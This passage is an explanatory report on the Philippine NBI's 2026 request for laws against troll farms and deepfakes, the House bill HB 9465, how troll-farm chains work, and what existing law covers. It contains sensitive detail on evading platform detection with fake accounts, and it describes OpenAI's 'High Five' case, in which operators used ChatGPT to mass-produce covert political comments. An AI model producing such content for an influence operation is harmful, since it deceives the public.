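# The Philippine NBI's request for a law against troll farms and deepfakes

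## What did the NBI ask for, and what has Congress done since?

On 23 May 2026, Melvin Matibag, director of the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), said the bureau wanted Congress to pass a law against troll farms. These are organised, usually paid groups that run many social media accounts to push a message or attack a target while hiding who is behind it. He also wanted Congress to deal with deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The NBI is part of the Department of Justice. It investigates serious crime nationwide, including computer crime, and gives its evidence to state prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges.

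Eleven days later, on 3 June, the House of Representatives passed House Bill 9465, the proposed Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, which covers much of what the NBI asked for. The bill would criminalize knowingly spreading false information with intent to cause public harm. Journalists and human rights groups fear that officials would use it against their critics. It has since stalled in the Senate.

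### The remarks of 23 May

Matibag was speaking at the Saturday News Forum, a press event in Quezon City. He mixed Filipino and English, according to The Manila Times' *NBI seeks specific law to go after troll farms* (2026), so the English quotations in the newspapers are partly translations and their wording varies. But the newspapers agree that he said the bureau had no "legal basis or legal cover" to go after troll farms and was "probably proposing a bill".

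Most of the detail comes from two longer accounts. INQUIRER.net published *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes* (2026) the same evening, and Manila Bulletin published *NBI seeks strong legal ground for 'search and destroy' operations* (2026) the next day. The phrase "search and destroy" may be the Bulletin's own, since it appears in the headline and opening paragraph but not in the article's quotations from Matibag.

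Matibag's request combined a power to monitor, a power to prosecute and rules on AI likenesses, but Congress could enact any one of these without the others.

Matibag wanted a bill to provide for the monitoring of troll farms, because no statute specifically does so. It is unclear what he meant by monitoring. It could mean reading public posts, which investigators can do much as anyone else can. It could also mean compelling platforms to hand over account records or getting inside private groups, which would be far more intrusive and need firmer legal authority. He said the NBI was already buying tools to detect and fight troll operations, but he did not name them.

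Matibag explained more fully why a power to prosecute was needed. The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, the main Philippine law on computer crime, gives investigators some basis to act when a fake account is part of a scam. His examples were financial and love scams run by remnants of the Philippine offshore gaming operators (POGOs), online gambling companies that served customers abroad until President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. banned them in 2024. But a troll farm may not cheat anyone out of money. Matibag said its accounts work together to make one source or storyline look organic, credible and widely accepted, and that the problem gets worse once real people spread the falsehood through genuine accounts. Since the NBI does not bring charges itself, "legal cover" in practice means an offence that prosecutors can charge and that covers the people running a network as well as the holder of a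 single fake profile.

When asked about AI likenesses, Matibag said the bureau's proposal covered them too, arguing that an AI portrayal in some way violates a person's privacy whether or not it is flattering.

He said that since he took office, the NBI had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts in coordination with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and that some of the people behind them already faced charges or investigation. The bureau had stopped announcing the removals but continued them daily.

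The figure seems slightly at odds with the complaint about legal cover, probably because the removals depend on Meta's cooperation. Meta can close an account under its own rules whether or not anyone has committed a crime, whereas a prosecution needs an offence. The number is hard to use as a measure of action against troll farms because Matibag did not separate scam accounts from political ones or say how many accounts belonged to networks. The newspapers that repeated the figure took it from him. If most of the 2,000 were love-scam profiles, the total is almost useless for measuring organised political deception.

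Matibag said the bureau would hold talks with lawmakers on AI misuse, fake accounts and organised online deception, but there is no public sign that it then submitted a draft bill of its own. Only members of Congress can file bills in the Philippines, so the bureau would have needed a legislator to file one for it.

### The Senate disturbances and the police response

The NBI made its request at a low point in its relations with the Senate. On 11 May senators elected Alan Peter Cayetano as Senate president in a 13-9-2 vote, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Majority senators take over Senate committee chairmanships* (2026). The same day, NBI agents tried to arrest Senator Ronald "Bato" dela Rosa inside the Senate building. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for dela Rosa, who was national police chief under former president Rodrigo Duterte, naming him as a co-conspirator in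 a crimes against humanity case. He had stayed away from the Senate since news of the warrant broke in November 2025.

*NBI chief Matibag did NOT step down* (2026), by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, describes the sequence of events. Dela Rosa ran, agents chased him on a staircase between the parking area and the session hall, and Cayetano granted him protective custody. The Senate cited nine NBI personnel in contempt and later turned them over to the bureau, which began its own investigation. On the evening of 13 May, there were gunshots on the Senate premises. Within days, Cayetano called on the Ombudsman, the official who investigates wrongdoing in government, to suspend Matibag, and accused him of lying to the president.

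False stories about Matibag were already spreading. On 12 May a YouTube channel published a video whose thumbnail announced that he had stepped down. Three more channels posted their own versions on 15 and 16 May, with changes to the colour saturation, face blurring and text placement. Several pro-Duterte Facebook accounts shared the image over the same days. VERA Files counted more than 300,000 views across the four channels. On 21 and 22 May, just before the press forum, Facebook users claimed that Matibag had lost his licence to practise law. One of them had 114,000 followers. VERA Files' *NBI chief Matibag did NOT lose law license* (2026) pointed out that only the Supreme Court can disbar a lawyer and that his name was still on its roll.

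The evidence does not establish that these channels were the kind of operation Matibag wanted powers against. Four channels reworking one image within five days looks coordinated, but channel owners who want views copy each other anyway, and VERA Files did not establish who ran the channels or whether anyone paid them. No published account of the forum reports Matibag mentioning the stories about himself, and the Manila Bulletin linked his remarks only to a general worry about fake accounts and AI during heated political controversies. Still, he was asking for power to monitor hostile accounts while supporters of a rival political camp were using such accounts against him, so it matters a good deal who would decide what to monitor.

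The Philippine National Police gave its support on 25 May. Its chief, Gen. Jose Melencio Nartatez, said in a statement that deepfakes and coordinated online harassment could threaten national security as well as individuals (INQUIRER.net, *Deepfakes, coordinated online harassment are public order concerns*, 2026). He backed closer work with the NBI and the Department of Information and Communications Technology.

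Nartatez, the police chief, however, described a smaller gap in the law than Matibag had. Matibag had said there was no legal basis for going after troll farms. Nartatez said current laws do provide a basis for action, but the cybercrime and libel statutes are often not enough against large, coordinated and AI-assisted operations. By his account, police could act without waiting for Congress. Manila Bulletin's *PNP backs calls for laws beefing up drive vs troll farms* (2026) reports his promise that police cybercrime units would intensify their monitoring and dismantling of suspected troll farms.

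### How a bill becomes law

The Philippine Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and a Senate of 24 members, and a bill needs three readings in each. At first reading, the chamber hears the title and sends the bill to a committee, which may hold hearings and may merge several bills into a single substitute. If the committee sends the bill back to the chamber, members debate it and may amend it at second reading. At third reading, they vote on the final text, which they can no longer change. The Constitution requires the three readings to fall on separate days and members to have printed copies three days before the last vote, unless the president certifies that the bill is urgent.

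The other chamber goes through the same steps. If the two versions differ, a bicameral conference committee writes a common text, which each chamber must then approve. The president can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law by taking no action for 30 days.

### From the priority list to the House vote

Lawmakers were working on the subject well before Matibag spoke. Sandro Marcos, the House majority leader and the president's eldest son, filed his original bill in 2025, according to a news article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. The Senate Committee on Public Information and Mass Media held a hearing on Senate bills 191, 1441 and 1490 on 15 December 2025. UNTV News' *Senate launches aggressive push to combat disinformation* (2025) listed coordinated trolling among the hearing's subjects.

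On 10 February 2026, the Legislative-Executive Development Advisory Council (LEDAC), where the president and congressional leaders agree on which bills to push, added an anti-fake news bill to its agenda, one of four new entries (Daily Tribune, 2026). The council wanted Congress to pass 21 bills by June (Manila Bulletin, 2026). *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reported that Sandro Marcos asked Congress in February to prioritize a disinformation bill as long as it was "balanced".

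On 13 May, ten days before the NBI request, the president's office was still holding to the June date. A Palace official said that morning that the change of Senate leadership should not slow the priority bills. Manila Bulletin's *Senate leadership change shouldn't slow down passage of priority bills* (2026) lists the anti-fake news bill among them.

HB 9465 reached the full House on 26 May, three days after the forum. The substitute bill merges 16 earlier bills, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It covers troll farms, bot networks and networks of fake accounts, as well as AI-made or altered media released without adequate disclosure, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported the next day. The Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility, a Philippine press freedom group, noted that the House received the bill and took it up in plenary on the same day, before the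 full text was on its website (CMFR, 2026). The bill also passed second reading that day.

On 2 June, Human Rights Watch called on lawmakers to withdraw the bill (*Philippines*, 2026), but the House passed it on third reading the next day. According to CMFR, most media and civil society groups began to examine the text closely only after that vote.

The House voted 286 to 3. Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference doesn't affect the outcome. GMA News' *House OKs bill punishing fake news peddlers with prison term, P2M fine* reported none, while Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026) and INQUIRER.net's *House approves anti-fake news bill on final reading* both reported seven. Seven is the more reliable figure because Digital Watch's *Philippine House passes anti-disinformation bill on final reading* attributes it to the House's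 own press bureau.

The NBI's request probably did not produce HB 9465, despite the order of events. Merging 16 bills into one would have taken longer than a weekend, the government had wanted a law of this kind since February, and Matibag spoke as though the bureau had yet to propose anything. At most, his remarks helped a bill that already had government backing by giving its sponsors a senior investigator's word that existing law fell short. He may also have spoken up because he knew the bill was about to reach the floor. The published accounts don't settle this, and he doesn't mention HB 9465 in any of them. The bill probably didn't need his help in the House, where only three members voted against it.

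### The stall in the Senate

The bill reached the Senate as control of the chamber was changing for the second time in little more than five weeks. In June a new majority declared every leadership post vacant, including Cayetano's. It lacked the 13 votes needed to elect a Senate president, VERA Files reported, so it made Sherwin Gatchalian acting president. Gatchalian formally took over on 17 June at a special session called by President Marcos, according to *Gatchalian-led Senate overhauls committee heads under new majority bloc* (Campued, 2026).

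Committee posts changed along with the leadership. Senator Robinhood Padilla kept the chair of the Committee on Public Information and Mass Media through the May reshuffle, DZRH reported, but the June reshuffle left the committee without a chair. It still had none on 10 August, when Cepeda wrote that it had yet to start discussing the Senate's own bills on disinformation. Cepeda was probably describing the committee since its reorganisation, which would reconcile this account with UNTV's report of a hearing the previous December.

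Other priority bills are delayed too. When President Marcos gave his annual address to Congress in late July, only two of his administration's 53 priority bills had become law, according to GMA News' *Only 2 of 53 Marcos priority bills enacted* (2026). HB 9465 was one of 15 that had passed the House but were still in committee in the Senate, along with a land use act and the abolition of the travel tax. The delay is therefore weak evidence that senators dislike the bill, but it has given opponents time to organise.

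The last direct report on the bill's progress is *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), a 2 September interview by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. It said the bill was still awaiting Senate approval. Three other Senate bills on the subject were pending before the same committee.

After that the evidence is indirect. The priority list on LEDAC's website is undated, but it must be from after July, because it counts as enacted an education measure that was still awaiting its final paperwork that month. The list includes the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, but not among the enacted bills. On 7 November the Ombudsman, Jesus Crispin Remulla, who oversaw the NBI as justice secretary until October 2025, said on a radio programme that the authorities could use existing laws such as libel against online disinformation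 but needed something more specific. He would probably not have said this if Congress had just passed such a law. Magbanua (2026) reported in *Remulla takes on FB, mulls tough regulation* that Remulla also called for a Philippine version of the US racketeering statute, which lets prosecutors pursue the heads of criminal organisations when direct evidence against them is scarce.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a Senate vote. The bill can still pass until the present Congress ends in mid-2028, after which it would have to be filed again.

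Matibag has remained NBI director despite calls for his suspension and reports of his resignation. *Matibag welcomes Pulong Duterte’s cyberlibel complaint* (Damicog, 2026) reported that on 23 October he welcomed an online libel complaint against him from Representative Paolo Duterte, a son of the former president. On 13 November, the Daily Tribune still identified him as NBI director in a story on cigarette smuggling, *NBI Urges Shipping Firm to Address P13B Cigarette Smuggling Allegations* (Damicog, 2026).

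## How do troll farms and political deepfakes work in the Philippines?

In the Philippines, a troll farm is usually a chain of subcontractors rather than a single office. A strategist plans a campaign to spread a client's message, influencers with large followings post it, and lower-paid workers use fake accounts to make it look popular. If the campaign goes well, real users share the message without being paid. Many people in the chain never learn who is paying, so an investigator who identifies the holder of a fake profile may still be several steps from the client.

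Researchers call this work an influence operation, meaning organised, paid and concealed activity to shape public opinion. The term is broader than disinformation because much of the content is praise, mockery or opinion, and some of it is true.

The standard account of the chain is *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), by Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes. Between December 2016 and December 2017, they interviewed six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts, and observed more than 20 Facebook groups and pages and Twitter accounts. Some interviewees gave them the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could compare the interviews with what the accounts had posted.

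Ong and Cabañes found their interviewees through contacts in advertising, who introduced them to lower-level workers. This made them likely to find advertising people at the top of the operations, and 20 interviews cannot show how many operations are organised the same way. But later researchers who recruited through other networks found much the same division of labour.

### From client to crowd

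The client is typically a politician. Strategists told Ong and Cabañes that clients also hired them between elections to contain a scandal, prepare for a future race or promote legislation. Some clients take little interest in the details. One strategist said a veteran politician running for president left the campaign's objectives entirely to her.

The strategist usually has a day job at a small local advertising or public relations agency and takes political work on the side. The strategist manages the budget, writes the core messages, decides when and where they should appear, and recruits everyone else. Strategists look for existing grievances. One attributed the success of the hashtag #NasaanAngPangulo ("Where is the president?"), which attacked then-president Benigno Aquino III, to public anger at his apparent absence after major disasters.

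The influencers in the 2018 study ran anonymous pages with between 50,000 and 2 million followers. Most days they posted jokes, celebrity news or inspirational quotes, and during campaigns they added paid material without disclosing it. Strategists paid them by the likes and shares they generated, which gave them a reason to be more provocative than their rivals. They also had to look unpaid. One influencer said clients sometimes insisted on obvious branding, but that followers leave once they decide an account is a paid stooge. The same influencer managed others during campaigns and found that those who truly supported the candidate produced 30 to 50 posts a day, while the rest produced about five.

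Operators of fake accounts do the repetitive work. They post a set number of comments a day, like and share the influencers' posts, and start arguments with supporters of rival politicians. Most of the operators Ong and Cabañes interviewed were junior staff in politicians' offices who got no extra pay for this work. One recent graduate, working for a mayoral candidate, got only 20 friends on her fake Facebook profile, while colleagues using sexualised profile pictures got 500. The researchers suspected she was sabotaging her own account.

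A manager of fake accounts described his methods in *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of the 2022 election. He started with 50 accounts, which he tracked in a spreadsheet. He registered them with separate SIM cards, checked their messages on a burner phone, and gave each one a character, using names and photographs from people he knew. To avoid detection by Facebook, he created accounts in batches of three, several hours apart. The news site Rappler uncovered a large network of similar accounts, whose invented owners included teachers and government employees, according to *Rewriting reality* (2025) by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ).

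The last stage depends on real supporters who have not been hired. Fake accounts create an impression of momentum, which makes these supporters confident enough to join in. Messages travel furthest when people rewrite them in their own words, so the strategist loses control at this point. Matibag was most worried about this stage, when genuine accounts start to spread the falsehood.

None of the people in the 2018 study described themselves as trolls. Strategists said they dealt only in half-truths, and influencers blamed unnamed others or "real supporters" for outright fabrications.

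### How the trade has changed since 2016

*Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) traces how campaign tactics changed from one election to the next. Civil society groups pressed platforms and officials to act against the largest partisan accounts, and by 2019 campaigns had moved to influencers with smaller followings, who are harder to trace. By 2022 much of the content no longer made false claims that a fact-checker could test. For example, Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, published comic sketches attacking "Len-Len", a character who stood for his main opponent, Leni Robredo. The sketches alluded to years of false stories about Robredo without necessarily repeating them.

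Gaw, Agonos and colleagues recorded how operations were organised by then. Six field researchers with contacts in government, marketing and outsourcing did 27 interviews, and kept the 22 in which they could confirm the interviewee had done this kind of paid work. Eight of the 22 ran operations and 14 worked in them, for both administration and opposition candidates. The teams now had data analysts and standard procedures, and could serve several clients at once. A politician's representative dealt with the head of the operation, and the staff below had no contact with the client.

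They also took steps to hide the money. One strategist described setting up a "make-believe agency" to sign the contracts, then dissolving it after the job. Workers hired through an official campaign or an agency might appear on its ordinary payroll under another job title, while others had no written agreement. The interviewees emphasised praise over attacks, though people describing their own covert work have an obvious reason to do so. One team promoted a candidate as the reincarnation of Manuel Quezon, a former president he resembled.

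In 2025 the chain was sometimes shorter. Lanuza and two colleagues did six months of fieldwork on local races before the midterm elections. In Laoag City, a Marcos stronghold, they found that groups of local vloggers had taken over the role of public relations firms and negotiated sponsorships and campaign work among themselves. Shared loyalty to the Marcos family let people coordinate without formal contracts, which makes it hard to tell where an operation ended and ordinary political support began.

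Fan culture makes the line even harder to draw. *'À la carte' influence operations* (Hanopol, Caling and Taruc, 2025) describes TikTok fan accounts devoted to Alice Guo, a former mayor, that used methods from earlier campaigns for the Marcoses and Dutertes. Some content creators need no client because the platform pays them. *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, by the journalist Regine Cabato for the Influence Industry Project, cites Rappler's estimate that pro-Duterte influencers were earning up to 20,000 pesos a day from YouTube after Duterte's arrest in March 2025.

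Cabato found that cruder methods returned in 2025, including identical text pasted across many accounts. One set of posts credited Duterte with a free college tuition law that Senator Bam Aquino had written. Accounts with Vietnamese names mocked another opposition senator, Francis Pangilinan, for the way he ate soup. She links the change to weaker enforcement by Meta, which also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to track posts on Facebook.

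### What the trade costs

*Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what this work costs. It estimates that campaigns for president and vice-president spent between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos (about US$11 million to US$27 million) on covert influencers.

The researchers began with interviews, but only 16% of the people they invited agreed to take part. They then scored influencer accounts against 18 signs of covert campaigning, covering whom the accounts connected with, how they behaved and what they posted, and identified 1,425 suspect accounts. To estimate the cost, they multiplied the number of relevant posts each account made between October 2021 and May 2022 by a price per post based on the account's follower count.

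The prices came from a public relations firm's records of what commercial brands had paid more than 300 influencers. To keep the estimate cautious, the team applied TikTok rates, which were the lowest, to every platform. This produced the higher total. For the lower total, the team assumed that the most expensive quarter of accounts worked for a fixed fee, and capped the cost of each at the 75th percentile.

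| Platform | Suspect accounts | Average posts per account | Cost if paid per post (million pesos) | Cost with fixed fees for the top quarter (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 207 | 252 | 939.4 | 311.4 |
| YouTube | 587 | 51 | 460.6 | 213.5 |
| TikTok | 544 | 15 | 94.3 | 47.5 |
| Twitter | 87 | 57 | 42.2 | 25.7 |
| Total | 1,425 | | 1,536.5 | 598.1 |

The two totals therefore depend on different assumptions about pay, and the true figure could lie outside that range. The researchers call the lower total a what-if exercise. Both totals count every suspect account as paid, although some owners were probably volunteers or were chasing advertising revenue. But both also leave out the extra fee an influencer might charge for risking his or her reputation, and the wages of people running fake accounts. It is hard to say whether these errors cancel out.

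News coverage has tended to leave out the uncertainty. VERA Files' *The power and cost of socmed influencers in the 2022 elections*, for example, reported that candidates had spent up to 1.5 billion pesos outside their declared expenses. The breakdown by candidate is even less certain. In the lower estimate, influencers who supported Marcos account for 351 million pesos and those who supported Robredo for 135 million, but the team had no data linking an influencer's support to a payment, and a popular candidate would also attract more unpaid posts.

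Individual prices from the interviews are more concrete, though each rests on one person's word:

- An influencer agreed to switch from attacking a politician to praising them for 500,000 pesos a month, plus luxury vehicles. The parties made the deal on a Ferris wheel in a shopping mall.
- A freelancer who led a small team making memes and attack videos earned 20,000 pesos a month for 40 items, and knew only the middleman.
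- The fake-account manager in the 2025 study put the value of 500 accounts at 100,000 pesos, or 200 pesos each.

If that last price is typical, a well-known voice costs much more than fake accounts. Little of the spending on either appears in official records. Cabato notes that in 2022 Robredo spent more than any other candidate on Facebook advertisements, while Marcos registered no spending on them, although there was widespread inauthentic activity in his favour.

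### Comm&Sense and "High Five"

In June 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc., a Philippine marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes how the accounts used ChatGPT at several stages of a campaign supporting President Marcos.

The operators asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most comments were no longer than ten words. They typically praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, the former president's daughter. Some used the nickname "Princess Fiona" for her. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical reports about the campaign.

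According to those pitches, the operation had set up five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI found the channels, which seem to have started posting in mid-February 2025, about three months before the midterm elections. All five posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other TikTok accounts posted the generated comments under them. On Facebook, the comments appeared below reports by mainstream news outlets, which had no apparent connection to the operation. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after the ban.

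The campaign produced thousands of comments, but none of those OpenAI identified had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2 of a six-level scale of impact, meaning it was active on several platforms but there was little evidence of real people spreading its content. The company also advised caution about the TikTok figures because so much of the activity there was fake.

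OpenAI did not explain how it linked the accounts to Comm&Sense, although the mix of political and commercial material fits a firm with several clients. It also did not name who was paying, so the case does not show that Marcos or his office ordered the campaign. Comm&Sense had not replied to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's request for comment when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*. Cabato reported that the company's website and social media pages later went offline.

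### InfinitUs and the Chinese embassy

The second case involves the government of China, which disputes parts of the South China Sea with the Philippines. Chinese online operations in the Philippines go back some years. In 2020 Facebook removed a network of 155 accounts with 130,000 followers that it said originated in China, according to PCIJ's *Have you come across pro-China propaganda* (2025). The network promoted politicians friendly to Beijing, including Rodrigo and Sara Duterte.

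In April 2025, Senator Francis Tolentino accused the Chinese embassy of paying InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a public relations firm in Makati, Metro Manila, to run a troll farm. He made the accusation at a hearing of a committee he chaired, weeks before the midterm elections. Santos (2025), in *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'*, reported that Tolentino cited a "service agreement" between the embassy and the firm.

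The work described in the agreement was to "openly provide information and convey the policies of the Chinese government", according to PhilSTAR L!fe's *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms*. Embassies everywhere hire firms to do that, so the agreement alone would not prove much. An alleged monthly report by InfinitUs from November 2024 was more damaging. Tolentino said the firm boasted in it of creating hundreds of fake accounts and drawing in about 50,000 people. The embassy and InfinitUs both strongly denied the accusations, Robles reported in the South China Morning Post.

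Better evidence came in October 2025 from Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against US interests in the Philippines*, which drew on the firm's internal documents and on former employees. In November 2021, the Chinese ambassador asked Filipinos on Facebook to share their favourite things about China. One of the hundreds of warm replies came from "Vince Dimaano", supposedly a young man. Reuters found from the documents that the account was fake and that the embassy had paid for it.

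Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined the account's posts for Reuters. "Vince" had praised China's coast guard and its Sinovac vaccine and regularly shared embassy content. The account had also posted business reviews virtually identical to those from two other accounts that Reuters had traced to InfinitUs. These posts support the finding that the profile was fake and part of a group, but the evidence that China paid for it comes from the documents.

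The fake accounts also shared posts from Ni Hao Manila, a news and culture outlet that published videos about China's naval strength and criticised Philippine security cooperation with the United States. It had about 115,000 followers on YouTube and 300,000 on TikTok, according to a version of the Reuters story on WorldPorts, a shipping news site. These counts are a poor guide to its real audience. A former employee said that InfinitUs had bought some of the outlet's likes and followers, and Graphika noticed TikTok videos with hundreds of likes and no comments.

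Meta later removed the fake profiles, according to NewsX. Beijing responded that it does not interfere in the internal affairs of other countries, the Philippine news site Interaksyon reported.

A newer case suggests that foreign and domestic networks can reinforce each other. In April 2026, PCIJ (2026) reported that fake accounts and pro-Duterte influencers had amplified the Chinese embassy's attacks on PCIJ after it published work on pro-Beijing influence operations. PCIJ was investigating its own attackers, so outside confirmation would be useful. The influencers may also be unpaid and repeat the embassy's line because it suits their own campaign against Marcos.

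### What deepfakes and other AI tools add

In April 2024 a video circulated online with audio in which Marcos seemed to order the armed forces to act against a foreign country. The Presidential Communications Office said that someone had manipulated the audio to sound like the president and that he had given no such order. During a confrontation at sea, a false order like this could do harm even if only a few people believed it for a few hours.

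Another fake showed Marcos apparently using drugs. Cabato reports that pro-Duterte influencers and accounts traced to China circulated it. Even a convincing video reaches few people if it is posted from an account with no followers, so its makers need a network of accounts or influencers willing to share it.

Much political AI content is not a deepfake in this sense. Cabato describes TikTok posts with AI-generated baby photographs of Duterte and pictures of monuments to him that do not exist. Their makers present them as entertainment, and the posts get around platform rules on AI-generated political endorsements. Lanuza and colleagues observed AI use becoming more aggressive as the 2025 elections approached. Politicians used it for cartoon-like greetings before the campaign period, and coordinated attacks on particular camps followed once the campaign had started.

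The clearest change is that language models have made comments cheaper to write. The strategists whom Ong and Cabañes interviewed avoided bots, which one called "stupid and obvious", and relied on people who knew local slang and humour. In 2019 a troll farm employee told Cabato that platform enforcement was forcing workers to customise their messages and make fake accounts look more natural. A language model can now produce hundreds of differently worded comments in minutes, but troll farms still have to pay for SIM cards, aged accounts and followers.

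Political fakes can be effective without being very realistic. The false reports in May 2026 that Matibag had resigned needed only simple edits to a thumbnail image. After Duterte's arrest, his supporters passed off photographs of protests abroad as rallies for him. Putting new captions on old pictures is still cheap and effective. Voice cloning is probably a bigger advance, because a recording of a private conversation used to be hard to fake and listeners have few visual clues to check.

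Deepfakes also make it easier to deny a genuine recording, an effect that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is AI-generated. Most listeners cannot check this themselves, so they judge the claim by whether they trust the politician, the government or the person who released the recording. In a country divided between Marcos and Duterte supporters, each side is likely to believe its own experts.

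### Does it change what people think?

Evidence that these operations change opinions is weak, partly because success is usually measured in likes, shares and comments, which the operators themselves sell. One strategist told Gaw, Agonos and colleagues that operations guarantee clients an agreed number of these, so a high count may show only that the supplier delivered the order. The figure of 50,000 people in the alleged InfinitUs report is also weak evidence, since a firm reporting to its client has an incentive to exaggerate.

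Platforms hold better data but release little of it. After the 2025 elections, TikTok said it had removed a million accounts and three networks for inauthentic behaviour in the two months before the vote. It did not say whom the accounts and networks had supported. The NBI's count of account removals leaves out similar information.

Opinion polls offer some hints about the effect of disinformation. VERA Files found that more than 80% of the narratives it monitored after Duterte's arrest favoured him, and the polling firm Pulse Asia recorded a shift in opinion on whether he should face trial at the International Criminal Court. Cabato suggests that disinformation may have contributed to that shift. PCIJ has also linked propaganda to changes in politicians' trust ratings. But the arrest itself may have changed many people's minds about sending a former president abroad for trial, even if they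 saw no fake posts. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know who saw the fake posts and compare them with similar people who didn't.

Local loyalties can also weaken a national campaign. In Laoag, residents told Lanuza and colleagues that the public quarrel between Imee Marcos and her brother was *away pamilya*, a family feud. She aligned herself with Duterte-backed candidates and still came first in the Senate vote there, while Duterte's allies did poorly.

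Disinformation can do harm without changing anyone's vote. Cabato reports that false claims denying the killings in Duterte's war on drugs led to widespread harassment of victims' families. A few hundred hostile accounts may be enough to make a family stop speaking in public, even if nobody else believes the posts.

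## What can investigators already do under existing law?

Matibag's claim that the NBI has no legal basis for going after troll farms is only partly right. No Philippine statute makes it a crime to run one, but investigators can already act on many of the things troll farms do, such as impersonating real people, defaming rivals and publishing false news that endangers public order. With a judge's approval, they can also order internet companies to disclose who is behind an account. Between elections, though, it is generally legal for a few people to pose as a large crowd, provided they invent the names and don't defame anyone.

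### Which offences could apply

The main statute is the *Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012*, which the NBI and the national police enforce. Four of its offences could apply to a troll farm. Prosecutors can also use the Revised Penal Code, the country's general criminal code. If the offender used information technology, Section 6 of the Act raises the penalty for any crime in the code by one degree, a step on the code's scale of punishments.

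| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | The accused intentionally acquired, used or possessed another person's identifying information without right | 6 to 12 years in prison, a fine of at least 200,000 pesos, or both; one degree lower if there is no damage yet |
| Computer-related forgery | The accused made inauthentic data without right, intending others to treat it as authentic for legal purposes, or knowingly used such data in a dishonest scheme | 6 to 12 years, a fine of at least 200,000 pesos, or both |
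| Computer-related fraud | The accused entered, altered or deleted data without authority, or interfered with a computer system, and caused damage with fraudulent intent | As for identity theft |
| Online libel | The accused publicly and maliciously made a discreditable claim about an identifiable person | About 4 to 8 years, or a fine |
| False news (Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code) | The accused published as news a false report that may endanger public order or damage the interest or credit of the State | 1 to 6 months and a fine; 6 months to 6 years if committed online |

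Identity theft is the most useful of these against fake accounts, but it applies only if an account uses a real person's details. The fake-account manager interviewed about the 2022 election could face this charge because he used the names and photographs of people he knew. It would not cover an operator who invents a name and generates a face with AI.

The Supreme Court narrowed the offence a little in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), its main ruling on the Act. It said the offender must have an illegitimate purpose, and that acquiring or passing on information people have made public themselves is not theft. The Court said this in response to journalists' fears, so the Court probably would not excuse someone who copied a public profile to impersonate its owner.

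Fraud fits scams much better than politics, because a troll farm usually takes nothing from the readers it deceives.

The phrase "for legal purposes" is a serious obstacle to using the forgery offense against deepfakes. The offense suits a fake court order or a doctored contract, but the maker of a fake political video typically wants viewers to believe it, rather than a court or government office to act on it.

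Libel law protects reputations, so it does not cover a false story that praises a politician. If the target is a public figure, prosecutors must also prove actual malice, meaning that the author knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. Gross carelessness is not enough. For private individuals, the law presumes malice, and even a true statement can be libel if the author had no good reason for publishing it. Online libel is still used against journalists such as Philip Lustre. In November 2026, the Justice Department was investigating procedural lapses in his case, according to *DOJ probes due process lapses in journalist Philip Lustre's arrest* (Murcia, 2026).

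Article 154 comes closest to a general offence of spreading false news. It applies to anyone who causes false news to be published, so it could cover a strategist who never posts anything. Prosecutors must show that a false report was presented as news and could endanger the public or damage the State, but they don't have to show that disorder followed. Comic sketches, praise and insults would rarely qualify, and by 2022 these made up much of the content that campaigns paid for.

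Two lesser offences concern false names. Article 178 of the code punishes publicly using a fictitious name to conceal a crime or cause damage, and the SIM Registration Act of 2022 punishes registering a SIM card under a fictitious identity. An operator with dozens of SIM cards may well have broken the second law before posting anything, but the charge does not address political activity and carries at most two years in prison.

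The Cybercrime Prevention Act can also be used against people above the account holder. Anyone who wilfully helps with identity theft, forgery or fraud commits a separate offence. If a senior person in a company knowingly commits a cybercrime for its benefit, the company faces at least double the fine, up to 10 million pesos. The limit is 5 million if managers' failure to supervise staff made the crime possible. The section on companies cites section 7 for the fines, apparently a drafting mistake, since they are in section 8.

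### What the 2024 election rules covered

The Commission on Elections (Comelec) came closer than Congress to banning troll farms. Resolution 11064, its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), prohibited several methods of spreading false information for or against a candidate:

- fake accounts, bots and groups of fake supporters
- coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while misleading people about who is behind them
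- deepfakes, and real images placed in a misleading context
- AI-generated campaign material without the required disclosure

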